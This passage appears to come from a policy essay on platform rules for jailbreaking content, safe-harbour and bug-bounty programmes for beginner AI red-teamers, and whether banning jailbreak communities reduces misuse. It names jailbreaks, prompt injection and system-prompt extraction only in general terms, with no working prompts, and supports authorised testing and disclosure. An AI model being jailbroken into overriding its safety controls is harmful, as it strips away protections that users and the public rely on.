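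Some members moved to Discord and also took their prompts to decentralised platforms, where no single company can delete them. McCarthy, the forum's organiser, might have started selling a course even without the ban, but losing a large free forum was a good reason to find another business.

X's new terms took effect on January 15, 2026. According to PiunikaWeb, they forbid "jailbreaking", "prompt engineering" and "prompt injection" intended to override safety controls, and X can close the accounts of people who do it. X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) described the change only as "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services". X revised its terms again on October 9, but its *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) doesn't list jailbreaking among the changes, so the ban presumably still stands.

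X's rule against jailbreaking is narrower than it sounds. X needed its own rule because SpaceXSI's terms don't apply to people who use Grok inside X. A student who jailbreaks Grok there is clearly breaking the rule. It probably doesn't cover someone who posts a technique for jailbreaking ChatGPT, because that doesn't interfere with X's services. Pliny, who was among the first to notice the new wording, built much of an audience with posts like that.

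YouTube's rule against instructional hacking caused the dispute with Kody Kinzie in 2019. The platform now gives more weight to a video's purpose. It prohibits hacking lessons meant to help people steal passwords, compromise personal data or seriously harm others, with exceptions for educational material. It would probably allow a talk on why jailbreaks work, but not one that helps viewers take over a stranger's email agent.

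GitHub is more permissive. It explicitly allows security research that could also be used to cause harm, including working attack code, but not material that directly supports an unlawful attack in progress. PiunikaWeb reported in December 2025 that GitHub was removing jailbreak repositories, but the report didn't name any.

Udemy and Maven make money from selling courses, so they have a more direct interest in the lessons. Udemy carries Sidana's course and Maven lists McCarthy's, so both evidently accept jailbreaking as a subject. Marketplaces can also check lessons more easily than Reddit or YouTube can, because they know who the teachers are and have far fewer courses to review than YouTube has videos. They could ask to see the exercises and refuse any that make students attack a live product without permission.

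### Safe harbours and bounties for beginners

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish or sue researchers who test a system in good faith and follow the rules. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for a legal promise not to sue these researchers and a technical promise not to close their accounts for doing the research. The technical promise matters more to most students, because they are far more likely to be banned than sued.

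Neither promise protects anyone from prosecution, because a company can't rule that out. The US Justice Department partly addressed this in 2022 by announcing that it wouldn't charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop private lawsuits. It was also written for security flaws, and it's unclear whether a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to insult somebody counts as one.

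In January 2026 the bug bounty company HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. CyberScoop reports that it extends to AI safety and unintended behaviour, so it covers cases that the Justice Department's policy may miss. Adoption is voluntary, and each organisation can give permission only for its own systems. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance excludes research done for extortion. It also tells researchers to ask first if they aren't sure something is allowed, which is good advice for beginners because they may not recognise a borderline case.

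In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and a larger group went beyond protection for individuals and proposed standard reports for AI flaws, broad disclosure programmes, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. Casey Ellis, founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, made a similar case in *Safe harbor and the future of AI flaw reporting*. A standard report would particularly help newly trained testers, who may find a real flaw but describe it too poorly for anyone to reproduce it.

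Someone who has just finished a course can try a few existing programmes. Gray Swan's beginner challenges are the safest, because the company provides the targets and wants people to attack them. Beginners can also use Anthropic's reporting programme for Fable 5, which runs through HackerOne. Getting the model to reveal its system prompt doesn't count, so a student who has learned only how to do that will have nothing to report. OpenAI runs a bug bounty for vulnerabilities in its systems and asks hackers to act in good faith.

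0DIN pays for jailbreaks of many companies' models, which makes it attractive to beginners. But a bounty from 0DIN doesn't come with permission from OpenAI or Google, so a student who earns one could still lose their account with the company whose model they jailbroke. Spending an hour reading one programme's rules with the class would probably prevent more trouble than a general lecture on ethics.

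### Whether bans reduce misuse

The argument against banning jailbreaking communities is that they move somewhere harder to watch. RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement* makes this case about Reddit, arguing that when people can't discuss weaknesses in public, the weaknesses remain and companies find it harder to learn about them. This is plausible, since OpenAI could read the old forum as easily as anyone else but would need to be let into a private Discord server.

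But not everyone follows a community to an unfamiliar site. Most accounts in Shen and colleagues' study posted a jailbreak only once, and people with such mild interest probably won't move. After Reddit banned nearly 7,000 forums in 2020 for hate speech and harassment, it counted 18% fewer users posting hateful content, according to The Verge's *Reddit reports 18 percent reduction in hateful content*. That figure is Reddit's own and covers only Reddit, so it doesn't show what people did elsewhere. It does suggest that closing forums can reduce casual participation, though by less than one might hope.

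Casual users, however, do little of the damage. The damage per success mattered most in the worked example of misuse, and the people most likely to do serious damage are also the most likely to follow the forum to Discord or use a criminal one. Trim, for example, never needed Reddit. A ban on a whole community therefore probably prevents a lot of minor misuse, such as writing rude songs, but very few crimes, and it makes the remaining members harder to observe.

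Account bans can be targeted more precisely, because the company can see what a person asked for. It can warn a student who tried to make the model talk like a swearing pirate and remove someone who spent a week asking about nerve agents. Bans don't stop people who use stolen accounts or open-weight models, but a persistent attacker has to spend time and money getting around them. They would work better if companies gave beginners an authorised place to practise, because anyone who kept attacking the live product would then have less of an excuse.

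Sites could draw a similar line between working prompts and lessons about how they work. In CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Ben Hayum treats a prompt as more widely available than a technique when both are published openly, and proposes that the government weigh this when assessing a jailbreak. Hayum also wants two federal agencies to test reported jailbreaks and authorise their disclosure. If the government made teachers wait for that authorisation, it would face a serious First Amendment challenge, because American courts are especially hostile to rules that require official approval before publication. A website could remove working prompts for dangerous tasks while developers fix their models, and leave the lessons up, without raising that problem.
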